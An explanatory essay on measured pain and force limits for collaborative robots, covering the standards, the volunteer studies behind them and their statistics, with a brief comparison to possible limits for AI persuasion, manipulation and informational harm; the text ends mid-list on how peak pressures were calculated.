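# Measured harm limits in collaborative robot standards, and whether AI persuasion, psychological harm and informational harm could have them too

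## What a harm limit is and which robot standards contain one

A robot that traps a worker's hand against a table may press on it with at most 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram load. If the hand is free to move away, the robot may hit it with up to twice that force. Both figures are harm limits, which are numbers in a standard or rule that a product must not exceed, set to prevent a named effect on people. For robots that work beside people, that effect is the onset of pain.

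The figures stand in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers. Its table of limits covers 29 points on the body, grouped into twelve regions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, adopted the same values in its own specification for these robots. Six of the regions give an idea of the range:

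| Body region | Peak pressure when clamped (N/cm²) | Force when clamped (N) | Force in a free impact (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | no value |
| Face | 110 | 65 | no value |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 220 |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 280 |
| Thighs and knees | 220–250 | 220 | 440 |

Each body region has one limit for force and another for pressure, which is force divided by the area it acts on. A robot that exceeds either limit fails. An edge or corner concentrates force, so 140 newtons on half a square centimetre produces a pressure of 280 newtons per square centimetre, above the 190 to 200 that the table allows on the back of the hand. With a large padded surface, the pressure may be negligible, but a hard enough push can still overload the deeper tissue or knock the person over. The table's blank entries for the head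 and face are consistent with DGUV's instruction to lay out the workplace so that the robot does not reach the head.

### Why some robots lost their fences

A collaborative robot is an industrial robot, usually a jointed arm, that shares its working space with people while it moves. Factories keep most industrial robots behind fences, or use light curtains and pressure mats that stop the machine when somebody steps in. These are the ordinary safeguards in OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter that the US workplace safety regulator wrote for its inspectors.

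A fence protects people by shutting them out of the job, and that has a price. In the introduction to ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), the committee behind the specification pointed out that companies often cannot automate a task at all if some part of it needs a person. People cope well with imprecise work, while robots are exact, strong and tireless. The committee wanted both at the same bench, and it recognised four ways of getting there:

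- In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still with its power on while a person is in its space, and carries on once the person has left.
- In hand guiding, a worker steers the arm directly, for instance to lift a heavy box onto a truck, and the arm moves only while the worker holds down a control.
- In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows down and then stops before it can touch anyone.
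- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but it must stay under the limits for force and pressure.

Power and force limiting is the only method that needs a table like the one above, because it is the only one whose designers accept that a moving robot will sometimes bump into someone. It is also the method that usually lets the robot work without a fence. The list of methods has since shrunk from four to three. OSHA had already noted that a monitored stop is never used alone, and IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a summary by a member of the ISO robotics committee, lists only the other three as types of collaboration in the 2025 standard.

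A weak robot can still be dangerous if its job is dangerous. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea, who leads the ISO working group on industrial robot safety, made this point at a 2016 conference with the example of a "wimpy" robot that handles a knife. ISO has since dropped the term "collaborative robot" from its main standard. In ISO's *Robotics* (2025), only an application can be collaborative, meaning the arm together with its gripper, workpiece, program and surrounding equipment. People still use the term, but a harm limit for robots always applies to a particular machine doing a particular job.

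### The standards, their dates and their legal weight

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2011 edition had two parts, one for the robot itself and one for the finished installation. Neither covered robots that touch people in much detail, so in February 2016 ISO published a supplement, ISO/TS 15066. It gives the committee's reasons for allowing robots to work without a fence separating them from people, and lists the harm limits in an annex. The committee noted that it expected the values to change in later editions.

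In February 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, after nearly eight years of work according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Most of ISO/TS 15066 went into Part 2, with the limits in Annex M. ISO still lists ISO/TS 15066 as current, but marked it for revision in June 2025. ISO's draft *Safety of machinery* also contains limits on force, pressure and energy for contact with the moving parts of machines in general.

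ISO 10218 applies to workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. The standard excludes healthcare, household products, service robots open to the public, and machines that lift or carry people. It therefore doesn't cover a robot that helps a patient out of bed, even if its arm is similar to a covered robot's. Personal care robots have had a different kind of standard, ISO 13482, since 2014.

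The "TS" in ISO/TS 15066 stands for technical specification. ISO publishes one when a subject is still under technical development, or when its members cannot yet agree on a full standard. The text can be used immediately, and ISO collects feedback and may later turn it into an International Standard, which is roughly what happened here. An International Standard has more agreement behind it, but unlike a law, it is still voluntary.

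The EU's Machinery Directive sets essential health and safety requirements that a manufacturer must meet before selling a machine. An annex to *EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the European edition published by the standards committee CEN, describes the standard as "one voluntary means" of meeting them. If a manufacturer follows the standard, authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity begins only when the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission did so for the 2025 robot standards on 7 September 2026, through *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026). The listing lapses on 20 January 2027, when a new Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive.

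Both ISO/TS 15066 and the 2025 standard place the limits in an "informative" annex, which gives guidance, rather than in the "normative" parts, which contain requirements. The European presumption of conformity attaches to the normative clauses, so the 140-newton limit is formally only guidance. In practice, however, DGUV treats a robot that exceeds the limits as having failed the requirements, and OSHA has its inspectors check whether someone has measured forces and pressures and compared them with the tables. A limit can evidently govern practice without being law, provided that the people who check machines agree to use it.

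### Dose, response and contact

A dose, a term from toxicology, is the measurable quantity that causes an effect. For a trapped hand, the dose is force or pressure, and for hearing loss, it is sound level combined with the hours spent in the noise.

A dose-response curve shows what share of people have a given effect at each dose. Suppose a researcher presses a probe into the palms of 100 volunteers, and 10 of them report pain by the time the pressure reaches 100 newtons per square centimetre, 50 by 200 and 90 by 300. These invented figures give three points on a dose-response curve. The curve is built from the volunteers' 100 individual pain thresholds. A pain threshold is the lowest force or pressure that a person reports as painful at a particular spot.

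A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of measurements fall. Among the invented volunteers, the 50th percentile of the pain thresholds is 200 newtons per square centimetre, because half of them began to feel pain below that pressure. The 75th percentile, also called the third quartile, would lie between 200 and 300.

The robot standards also distinguish two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part against something else, for example when a gripper comes down on a hand resting on the workbench. In transient contact, the body part can move away, as when the arm bumps the shoulder of someone walking past. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* describes the force in an impact as rising quickly to a peak and quickly dropping again, whereas in a pinch it builds slowly and then stays constant. People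 tolerate the short peak better, which is why the limits for transient contact are doubled. DGUV regards a factor of two as cautious, since the literature it drew on mostly supports a larger one.

### Seven steps from an effect to a tested product

Setting a harm limit for any product takes roughly the same sequence of tasks. The robot limits are a useful example because their makers completed all of them.

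1. Choose the effect to prevent. For robots this is the onset of pain, a milder event than a wound or a fracture. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* takes ISO/TS 15066 to rule out any contact that goes beyond it.
2. Choose the dose. It has to cause the effect, and an engineer has to be able to measure it on a machine. Force and pressure qualify on both counts.
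3. Build an instrument. Researchers at the University of Mainz, who ran the pain study behind the pressure limits, used devices developed specially for it.
4. Measure people. The Mainz group tested 100 volunteers. Nobody did the same for the force limits, which come from a review of 180 publications, so the two columns of the table rest on different kinds of evidence.
5. Decide whom to protect. People differ, and any single number settles how many of them may feel the effect. A limit at the 10th percentile of pain thresholds would spare about nine people in ten, and one at the 75th would spare only the least sensitive quarter. DGUV's pressure limits are third quartiles.
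6. Convert the result into a design limit. A programmer can set the speed of an arm but cannot set how much a collision will hurt, so engineers need a way to get from the permitted force to a permitted speed.
7. Test the product. The company that installs the robot lets it clamp or strike a measuring device and compares the readings with the table. DGUV asks for new measurements after a change of program, because a different movement can produce a different force.

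Two of these steps, choosing the effect and deciding whom to protect, are judgements about how much harm is acceptable, which measurement can inform but not settle. The other five are technical work, and if any one of them fails, nobody can apply the limit.

Robots have some natural advantages here. Pain comes at once, the volunteer can report it, it stops when the pressure stops, and a probe in a laboratory does much the same thing to the skin as a gripper in a factory. The harms that people now attribute to AI systems such as chatbots have few of these features. Four terms cover most of them:

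- Persuasion is influence on what people believe or do that works through facts and reasons.
- Manipulation is influence that works by deception or by exploiting weaknesses, as when a sales chatbot invents a deadline to hurry a customer.
- Psychological harm is lasting distress, dependence or worsened mental health, for instance in someone who can no longer get through a day without a companion chatbot.
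- Informational harm is damage done by false statements or by the exposure of private facts, such as a chatbot's claim that an innocent person has a criminal record.

Being persuaded by good reasons is no injury, so anyone who wanted to limit persuasion would already have trouble with the first step, naming the effect to prevent. The effect is easier to name for the other three harms, but the trouble may start with the dose. The counterpart of 140 newtons might be hours of use, a number of messages, a rate of false statements or some property of the model itself, and it is far from obvious which. A harm that fails at one step may still pass others. A researcher might measure an effect on volunteers well but have no way to turn the result into something a developer can design to, and a regulator might have a sound test for a product but no agreed number to test it against. Each harm therefore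 needs to be compared with the robot case at each of the seven steps.

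## Choosing the onset of pain and measuring it in volunteers

Germany's accident insurers published their first limits for collaborative robots in 2009, aiming to prevent wounds and broken bones. *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) quotes the rule behind the limits, which let a robot press on the skin and the tissue under it as long as it caused no deep, bleeding wound, no fracture and no other lasting damage to the skeleton. Read literally, the rule allowed bruises. The insurers took the limits from a literature search and offered them only as a guide, because researchers knew little about what contact with a robot does to the body.

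ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, bases its limits on the onset of pain. Yamada and colleagues in Japan had already published measurements of what they called human pain tolerance in 1996 and 1997, and applied them to the design of robots that work near people. Their volunteers ended each test themselves with a hand switch, as volunteers in later German tests did. Behrens and Pliske (2019) cite this work in *Human-Robot Collaboration* as evidence that people can take considerably more force from a blow than from clamping before it hurts. When the Mainz group reviewed the literature in 2010, it found no systematic, standardised measurements of pain across the whole body.

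### Why pain and not injury

Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, give two reasons why ISO chose the onset of pain. First, there were no accurate data on slight injuries, and collecting them would be practically and ethically difficult. Second, pain begins at a lower load than slight injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone.

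There is little data on when minor injuries such as bruises begin. Researchers have tested dead bodies and animals, but usually at loads heavy enough to kill. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, add that pig tissue, though physically similar to ours, cannot show how a conscious person reacts. Live volunteers are the obvious alternative, and ethics committees do not rule them out altogether. According to *Collisions with robots without risk of injury* (2014), researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute, an applied research centre in Magdeburg, were trying to find out when contact with a robot begins to injure. But by 2021 only one pilot study had examined the onset of injury in more than one volunteer.

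The argument for a pain limit depends on pain starting at a lower force than bruising. Someone who walks into the edge of a table feels pain at once and sees the bruise later, but that delay doesn't show that pain takes less force. The Mainz researchers could compare the two forces in their volunteers because they inspected the skin after every press.

German insurers also had a practical motive. In a risk assessment, they count light contact of this sort as an unpleasant event, not an injury, and DGUV wanted a criterion for such events that machines could be tested against.

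### The Mainz study

The University of Mainz ran the study from 2011 to 2014 as DGUV project FP-0317, on a machine built by DGUV's research institute, the IFA. The 100 volunteers, 57 men and 43 women, were healthy and aged 18 to 66, with a median age of 31.5. Forty worked in metalworking firms, and the rest were students and staff of the university and people they knew. The team excluded people who took painkillers or had conditions such as diabetes, a bleeding disorder, chronic pain or depression. Compared with the general public, 77 of the volunteers scored below average for neuroticism, a personality trait marked by worry and distress.

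Robot experts on a German standards committee helped choose the 29 body points. The group left out the eyes and larynx as too dangerous, women's breasts as too sensitive, and the feet because factory workers wear safety shoes.

After ten practice presses, meant to take away any fear of the machine, a measurement went like this:

1. The volunteer sat or stood in the rig, and supports held the body part still.
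2. The examiner lined up a square plunger, 14 millimetres on a side with rounded edges, at a right angle to the chosen spot.
3. The machine pushed with a force that grew by 5 newtons every second. At the temple, the jaw muscle and the neck, it grew by only 2.
4. The volunteer pressed a button when the growing feeling of pressure turned into a just noticeable pain, and the plunger drew back.
5. The volunteer rated the pain from 0 to 20, and the examiner looked at the skin for marks.

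According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, people could sense their own threshold precisely because the force rose slowly and steadily. A typical press on the fingertip lasted about 12 seconds, so a one-second hesitation added 5 newtons to a reading of about 58. If the force had risen faster, the readings would have depended as much on reaction time as on pain.

Each volunteer went through three rounds, usually over two days, with 87 presses in total for a man and 84 for a woman. In *Pressure pain thresholds*, a journal article on the same study, Geissler, Letzel and colleagues add that the presses came in random order and that no spot was pressed twice in a row.

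The researchers suspected that people feel pain where the pressure is highest, even if the total force is modest. To test this, they needed to map the pressure under the plunger. They first laid a loose film under a round plunger, but the film crinkled, and the volunteers felt the folds as sharp points and stopped too early. The team then switched to a square plunger with a film glued to it. This film had 184 sensor cells of about one square millimetre each and took 100 readings a second. It could not cover the plunger's corners, where pressure tends to peak, so the researchers estimated the corner values from the cells next to them. Another laboratory later doubted that step.

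The pressure map partly supported the suspicion. Some volunteers could point to the spot that hurt, which was where the film had recorded the highest pressure. Pressure over bone was uneven, with pronounced peaks, while pressure over muscle was concentrated around the corners of the plunger. Geissler and colleagues conclude that peak pressure "could be relevant" for the onset of pain.

At the jaw muscle, the median pain threshold was 15 newtons, and the middle 80 per cent of volunteers lay between 9 and 26. At the fingertip of the non-dominant hand, the median was 58 newtons and the range was 35 to 102. The corresponding peak pressures were 66 and 185 newtons per square centimetre. Men's force thresholds were more than twice as high on the legs as on the head and neck. Most of the variation came from differences between volunteers rather than from the procedure. Women's thresholds were about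 a quarter lower than men's. Metalworkers' thresholds tended to be somewhat higher, though most of these differences could have been due to chance, and age made little difference.

### Adding blunt contact and blows

The Mainz study covers one kind of contact, a slow squeeze by a small hard object. Robots also have broad, padded surfaces, and they can hit people as well as trap them. The Fraunhofer Institute in Magdeburg tested these cases between 2015 and 2019, in three studies with 112 people in all.

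Behrens and Pliske explain why a limit has to treat small and large contact areas differently. Pain signals from the skin and the tissue below it converge in the spinal cord, which passes them on only when their sum is large enough. A few strong signals from a sharp corner can reach that level, and so can many weak ones from a broad surface. For a small contact area, the permitted force is therefore the pressure limit multiplied by the area. Once that product reaches the force limit, a larger area doesn't raise the permitted force any further. On the back of the non-dominant hand, where ISO's limits are 190 newtons per square centimetre and 140 newtons, the force limit would take over at about 0.74 square centimetres if the pressure were even. In practice the pressure is seldom even and nobody knows the exact contact area, which is why there are two separate limits.

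The Magdeburg researchers therefore used two contact bodies. The "semi-sharp" one copied the Mainz plunger, and the blunt one was a soft foam disc, 30 millimetres across, that spread the load to avoid pressure peaks. For clamping, they used an algometer, a device that presses on the body and records the force, of the kind that the IFA had supplied to Mainz. In Magdeburg, an examiner turned a crank to apply the force, and the volunteer held a switch to cut the drive when they first felt slight pain. For impacts, the researchers built a pendulum that could carry up to 20 kilograms and swing at up to 1.25 metres per second.

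Hitting volunteers required more precautions than squeezing them. Physicians from the university in Magdeburg examined every candidate and set the order of testing, beginning with the arms and legs. The team moved on to the head, chest and abdomen only after early results had shown that pain begins at forces well below those that cause injury. The physicians excluded the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it and a blow might make someone faint and fall, which left 28 points to test. The university's ethics committee approved all three studies, and an insurer covered the volunteers. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones that played nature sounds, so that they would not anticipate a blow and tense their muscles.

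After about 29,000 individual results, the insurer had paid no claims, and the team had seen no injuries, not even slight skin damage.

**Finding the threshold with repeated impacts.** In a clamp, the volunteer can stop the machine when pain begins, and the force at that moment is the threshold. An impact is over before anyone can react. The examiner therefore released the pendulum gently at first, caught it on the rebound, and released it again a little faster, about every five seconds, until the volunteer said "stop". The speed went up in steps of 0.05 metres per second, or 0.01 for the head. Peak force grows roughly in proportion to speed, so the force also rose in small steps, and the threshold lay between the forces of the last two impacts.

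Suppose that a blow of 180 newtons does not hurt a volunteer and the next one, of 195, does. The volunteer's threshold lies somewhere between the two, and more careful measurement of those blows cannot show where. Statisticians call such data interval-censored. Behrens and Pliske used the midpoint as their estimate, here 187.5 newtons. If the first blow hurt, they used half its force. If even the fastest swing did not hurt, they used the force of that swing, which underestimates that person's threshold. Smaller steps in force would narrow the interval but require more blows to the same spot. Earlier research found no clear evidence that repeated brief impacts shift the threshold, but this does not establish that they have no effect.

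For blunt contact, the Magdeburg thresholds were higher for impacts than for clamping at every point, but by widely varying ratios. At the 75th percentile, the impact threshold was 1.1 times the clamping threshold at the temple, 1.2 times at the breastbone, 1.3 times at the abdomen and 2.8 times at the end joint of the dominant forefinger. ISO's uniform factor of two therefore looks strict for fingers and lenient for the front of the trunk, which is hard to reconcile with DGUV's view that the factor is cautious. The comparison is rough, though, because at most points the clamping and impact tests used different volunteers.

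The Magdeburg team first wanted blue-collar workers to make up at least 30 per cent of each group, on the theory that manual work makes people less sensitive to pain. It found no significant difference and dropped the requirement, which made it easier to recruit equal numbers of women and men.

### Two Korean studies

Researchers at Kyung Hee University in South Korea repeated the clamping experiment twice. In the first study, Park and colleagues tested 90 men aged 20 to 50 at 15 of the Mainz points, with a plunger of the same area that advanced one millimetre per second. Average thresholds ranged from 65 newtons per square centimetre at the arm nerve to 196 at the back of the hand. Men under 30 had lower thresholds than older men at every point, by 3 to 33 per cent. A dermatologist examined 4,050 photographs of the skin and found dents, redness and four scratches, nearly all of which faded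 within hours.

Han and colleagues then tested 40 men aged 20 to 29 at all 29 points, with both a hard and a soft contact body, and asked for two signals instead of one. The volunteer first signalled the onset of pain, which the researchers defined as a pain after which a person would still go on using the robot as it was. The operator then kept turning the wheel until the volunteer signalled that he could bear no more. For the soft body, average thresholds ranged from 24 to 107 newtons at the onset of pain and from 90 to 430 newtons at the maximum.

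| Study | Volunteers | Points | Contact | Signal to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muttray and colleagues | 57 men, 43 women | 29 | Clamping, hard | Pressure turns into just noticeable pain |
| Behrens and Pliske | 112 men and women | 28 | Clamping and impact, hard and soft | Slight pain |
| Park and colleagues | 90 men | 15 | Clamping, hard | Pain of 4–5 out of 10 |
| Han and colleagues | 40 men | 29 | Clamping, hard and soft | Onset of pain, then the most a person can bear |

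### How repeatable a report of pain is

Pain is subjective, and DGUV notes that the same person's pain threshold changes from day to day. A limit can still be useful if these changes are small compared with the differences between people. The usual measure of this is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of all the variation in a set of readings that comes from stable differences between people. The rest is treated as noise. With an ICC of 100 per cent, a second session would reproduce the first exactly.

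The Mainz group retested 40 of its volunteers, usually a week later, half with the same examiner and half with a different one. For force, averaged over the whole body, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 92 per cent with the same examiner and 95 per cent with a different one. At single points on the body it ranged from 53 to 96 per cent. Two examiners who tested the same people differed by 5 to 7 per cent on average. That is small compared with the differences among volunteers, whose thresholds typically ranged from 30 per cent below the group average to 42 per cent above it. Thresholds also rose by about 3 per cent from the first round to the third, which may be due to habituation or chance.

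Peak pressure was less repeatable than force. Its ICC over the whole body was 76 to 82 per cent, but with a change of examiner it fell to 24 per cent at the forehead and 19 per cent at the thigh. This matters because ISO's pressure limits come from peak pressures. The figures for individual points are uncertain because each group had only 20 people, and the forehead's ICC was 89 per cent when the examiner stayed the same. Geissler and colleagues nonetheless advise caution about peak pressures at the forehead, breastbone, abdomen and spine. In the first Korean study, 13 of the 15 points had acceptable repeatability in at least some comparisons. The back of the hand, which a gripper could easily hit, had poor repeatability in all of them.

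Two laboratories can both report high ICCs and still measure different thresholds if they word their instructions differently. The ICC measures how consistently people respond to the same instruction. Researchers studying pressure testing in clinics gave people several differently worded instructions about when to stop. The threshold differed significantly in five of the six comparisons between wordings, yet each wording was about equally reliable, with ICCs between 80 and 86 per cent.

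The robot studies described the target pain to volunteers in different words. In Mainz, volunteers waited for a just noticeable pain. Park and colleagues asked for pain of 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale and gave examples, including half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door, and the stage of a massage at which you feel that more pressure would injure you. Few people would call either of those the onset of pain. Han and colleagues, at the same university three years later, asked for 2 to 4 on a similar scale. Their 75th percentiles for pressure were lower than Park's at every body point tested in both studies, for example 61 newtons per square centimetre at the forehead against 124. The wording probably explains part of the difference, but the volunteers were also younger the second time and the apparatus was new.

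### Whether a pain limit is too strict

A robot that must not hurt anyone has to move slowly, so it gets less done. The Magdeburg researchers accept this but are uneasy about it. In early studies, bruising or swelling began at roughly three times the load at which pain begins, and the researchers have asked their field to discuss whether future standards should include a level based on slight injury. Han and colleagues go further and propose using the most pain a person can bear as the criterion. In their data, the load at that point was typically around four times the load at which pain began, and above the ISO limits almost everywhere. A day later, few of their volunteers had redness or bruises, and a specialist judged that none needed hospital treatment. Most were still sore at the breastbone and the base of the neck, but only when someone pressed there.

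The Magdeburg tests injured nobody, which supports setting the limit at the onset of pain. But the evidence for a threefold margin between the onset of pain and injury is thin, and the Mainz skin inspections give a reason to doubt that it holds for everyone. Volunteers could stop each of the 12,047 presses at the first pain, yet examiners found 16 bruises on ten people, eight of them women. One 65-year-old woman bruised at the pelvis after a press of 19 newtons, where the average woman's pain threshold was 33, so she bruised at less than three times the onset of pain. Still, there was only about one bruise per 750 presses. The bruises were small and healed, and none appeared after a first press at a given spot. A worker is unlikely to have the same patch of skin squeezed several times in a row. Muttray and colleagues conclude that the pain threshold is a safe limit for clamping in healthy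 people, but warn against applying it to the sick.

Han and colleagues based their proposal on tests of healthy men in their twenties who knew that the machine would stop when they asked. Factories also employ women and older people, and a worker with a hand under a gripper may have no stop button to press. ISO sets its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of volunteers' pain thresholds, which is already above many people's thresholds. In the Mainz data for the thigh, the 75th percentile of force was 75 newtons, but the most sensitive tenth of volunteers reported pain at 23 newtons or less. A standard that allowed three times the 75 newtons could expose people that sensitive to nearly ten times the force at which they start to feel pain.

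## Turning scattered pain thresholds into one number

A standard needs one number for each body point, but tests on volunteers produce hundreds of widely differing readings. In Magdeburg, Behrens and Pliske clamped a soft foam disc against the breastbones of 40 people, five times each. The force at which people reported pain ranged from 10 to 158 newtons, and half the readings were below 59. At the forehead, the readings ranged from under 3 newtons, the weight of 300 grams, to 294, the weight of 30 kilograms.

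Since most of this scatter comes from stable differences between people, averaging more presses would not make it go away.

### Why the 75th percentile

ISO's pressure limits are the 75th percentiles of the Mainz volunteers' pain thresholds, so about three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below the limit. This is hard to reconcile with the Magdeburg researchers' view that ISO/TS 15066 allows no contact beyond the onset of pain.

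A limit set at a high percentile of pain thresholds protects few people, because most people start to feel pain below that limit. This is easy to misread, because a doorway high enough for the 95th percentile of body height lets nearly everyone walk through.

Nobody involved seems to have published a reason for choosing the 75th percentile. Muttray and colleagues, who supplied the data, reported a range of percentiles and let the international committee decide how to use them. DGUV identifies the pressures as third quartiles in the notes to its table of limits, without further comment, and adds in a summary of the Mainz project only that specific pressures from the distribution went into the standards. The Magdeburg researchers, who dispute much else about the limits, used the 75th percentile in their own proposal because ISO had used it.

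Possible reasons for choosing the 75th percentile are that the pain at the threshold is barely noticeable, a well-planned workplace should make contact rare, and a low percentile would leave the robot very weak. These are guesses, and they would support the 60th or the 90th percentile about as well. The debate has been about whether a pain limit is too strict, with little criticism of the percentile itself.

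### Force limits from the literature

ISO regarded its force limits as preliminary because they came from a review of publications. Behrens and Elkmann pointed out in their workshop slides, *From Head to Toe* (2019), that both factors for impacts also came from the literature.

The force limits also target a different effect. According to DGUV, they mark the point below which injuries stay under grade 1 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (the most severe). Only the pressure column is therefore about pain, although people usually describe the whole table as a set of pain limits.

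The Magdeburg clamping tests with the foam disc show how far apart the two effects are. All figures are in newtons:

| Body point | ISO force limit | Median pain threshold | 75th percentile | Highest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 76 | 103 | 294 |
| Seventh neck vertebra | 150 | 33 | 53 | 146 |
| Shoulder joint | 210 | 52 | 69 | 168 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 59 | 90 | 158 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 36 | 63 | 157 |
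| Back of the hand | 140 | 107 | 143 | 263 |
| Thigh | 220 | 106 | 162 | 306 |
| Shin | 130 | 111 | 146 | 359 |

A robot could stay within ISO's force limit at the neck vertebra and the shoulder joint and still exceed every volunteer's pain threshold there. The limit is close to or below the 75th percentile of volunteers' thresholds only on the hands and lower legs.

This doesn't make the force limits dangerous. If bruising begins at about three times the load at which pain begins, as the Magdeburg researchers suspect, the median volunteer's breastbone would start to bruise at about 177 newtons, above the limit of 140. DGUV's view that the force limits are cautious could therefore be right about injury for a typical person, though it is wrong about pain. If the same ratio holds for volunteers whose pain begins at 10 or 20 newtons, the view might be wrong about injury for them too.

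### The factor for impacts

DGUV took the factor of two for free impacts from two publications, a 1997 Japanese study of pain tolerance and an article by Mewes and Mauser on limiting forces at crushing points. Fraunhofer researchers later searched more than 800 sources for better impact data. Behrens and Elkmann report that only a few of the studies dealt with impacts on volunteers. According to them, those few did not clearly specify which effect they had measured, and nobody could derive limits from them.

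In the Magdeburg team's later analysis, the ratio of impact to clamping thresholds ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 for the foam disc. For the small hard plunger, measured by peak pressure, it ranged from 1.4 to 5.6. The palm tolerated short blows from a hard object especially well, with an estimated threshold of 280 newtons per square centimetre, compared with 59 for clamping. Because no single factor fits these ranges, the team proposed separate limits for impacts. The proposal also includes values for the head, where ISO's table is blank, such as 150 newtons at the forehead.

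ISO allows 220 newtons in a free impact on the abdomen, double a limit that already exceeds most people's pain threshold. When the Magdeburg team hit 20 people there with the foam disc, the 75th percentile of their pain thresholds was 82 newtons and the highest was 183.

A weakness of the comparison is that ISO's impact limits apply to a body part that can move away, while the Magdeburg team had to strap the volunteers in place so that the pendulum would hit the right spot. The team argues that the pendulum's rebound makes up for this by ending the contact quickly, but concedes that reproducing a free impact exactly would have required matching the pendulum's mass to each body part.

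### A formula for any percentile

Reading a percentile straight off the data has drawbacks when a group has only 20 or 40 people. The result depends heavily on a few individuals and on how many of them happen to be women. The Magdeburg researchers therefore fitted a formula to the thresholds at each body point:

y = exp(b₀ + b₁x) · (q / (1 − q))^a

Here y is the force, or for the hard plunger the peak pressure, at which a share q of the group has begun to feel pain, and x is the share of men in the group. The values of b₀, b₁ and a come from the fit. When q is 0.5, the second part of the formula equals one, so the first part, exp(b₀ + b₁x), is the median threshold. The number b₁ measures how much higher men's thresholds are than women's, and a measures how widely thresholds vary from person to person.

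Statisticians call this a log-logistic distribution. The model includes sex using a method from the study of how long things last before they fail, with force in place of time. The curve for men is the curve for women stretched along the force axis by a fixed factor.

For the breastbone in a clamp with the foam disc, b₀ is 3.61, b₁ is 0.64 and a is 0.30. The researchers assumed a workforce with 70 per cent men, so x is 0.7. The 75th percentile then follows in three steps:

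1. The median threshold is exp(3.61 + 0.64 × 0.7) = exp(4.058), or about 58 newtons.
2. At q = 0.75, q / (1 − q) is 3, and 3 to the power of 0.30 is about 1.39.
3. The limit is 58 × 1.39, or about 80 newtons.

For a limit at the 5th percentile (q = 0.05), the second part of the formula shrinks to about 0.41 and the limit falls to 24 newtons. Reducing the share of people hurt at the limit from three quarters to one twentieth lowers the permitted force by 70 per cent.

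The formula also works in reverse, to give the share of women (x = 0) and men (x = 1) who would feel pain at a given force:

| Force on the breastbone | Women in pain | Men in pain |
|---|---|---|
| 24 N (5th percentile) | 19% | 3% |
| 80 N (75th percentile) | 93% | 61% |
| 140 N (ISO's force limit for the chest) | 99% | 91% |

A limit of 80 newtons would leave only one woman in 14 free of pain, compared with about two men in five, so it is a poor compromise between the sexes. Hardly anyone would be free of pain at ISO's actual force limit.

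With x = 0.7, the formula describes a group of people who are all somewhere between the sexes, not a mix of men and women. If you calculate the two sexes separately and combine the results, 80 newtons hurts about 70 per cent of the workforce, and the force that hurts 75 per cent is about 86 newtons. The error is small next to the uncertainty from the sample size, since the researchers' 95 per cent confidence interval for the limit runs from 66 to 96 newtons. It matters more at the low end, where the 24-newton limit, which should hurt 5 per cent, would hurt about 8 per cent.

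The researchers included the sex difference only at the 14 of 24 body points where it was statistically significant in at least two of the four kinds of test. At the others, including the forehead and the back of the hand, they set b₁ to zero, which gave men and women the same curve. Some of these zeros may be wrong. According to earlier research they cite, a study needs at least 41 people of each sex to have a 70 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and the group that took the blows to the head had ten of each.

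The physicians had ruled out testing volunteers' neck muscles, so Behrens and Pliske estimated the neck limit by multiplying their jaw muscle limit by 1.1, the ratio between the two spots in the Mainz force data. The team later multiplied the temple limit by 1.2 instead. Both are reasonable guesses, but readers of a printed table can't tell them from measurements.

### The dispute over the Mainz pressures

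To check its procedure, the Magdeburg team repeated the Mainz clamping test on a control group of five women and six men. The two laboratories found similar forces at the pain threshold but very different pressures. The median force at the jaw muscle was 14 newtons in Magdeburg and 15 in Mainz, and at the fingertip of the non-dominant hand it was 47 and 58 newtons, respectively. The median pressure at the jaw muscle was 26 newtons per square centimetre in Magdeburg and 66 in Mainz, and at the fingertip it was 53 and 185, respectively.

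The gap is widest where the flesh is soft. These are the 75th percentiles of peak pressure in newtons per square centimetre, with the first Korean study for comparison:

| Body point | Mainz (100 people), used by ISO | Magdeburg (11 people) | Park and colleagues (90 men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 124 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 40 | 91 |
| Lower back | 210 | 66 | 115 |
| Palm | 260 | 67 | 119 |
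| Back of the hand | 190 | 175 | 234 |
| Thigh | 250 | 78 | 94 |
| Shin | 220 | 210 | 145 |

The gap is even wider at the 90th percentile, where the pain threshold for the abdomen was 49 newtons per square centimetre in Magdeburg and 335 in Mainz. Averaged over all body points, the Mainz thresholds were almost three times as high.

The Magdeburg researchers think a pressure of 335 newtons per square centimetre is physically implausible. The abdomen is soft and spreads the load, so at least one square centimetre of the plunger should carry the force, and reaching that pressure would require about 335 newtons. The Mainz group's own force threshold at that spot was 36 newtons, which averages about 18 newtons per square centimetre over the plunger's face of 1.96 square centimetres.

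Peak pressure is not a direct reading, and the laboratories calculated it in different ways. The Mainz procedure, as Muttray and colleagues describe it, had several stages:

1. Smooth the readings of the film's sensor cells.
2. Multiply the cells on the plunger's rounded edge by a correction for their slope, which rises to 3.88 for the steepest.
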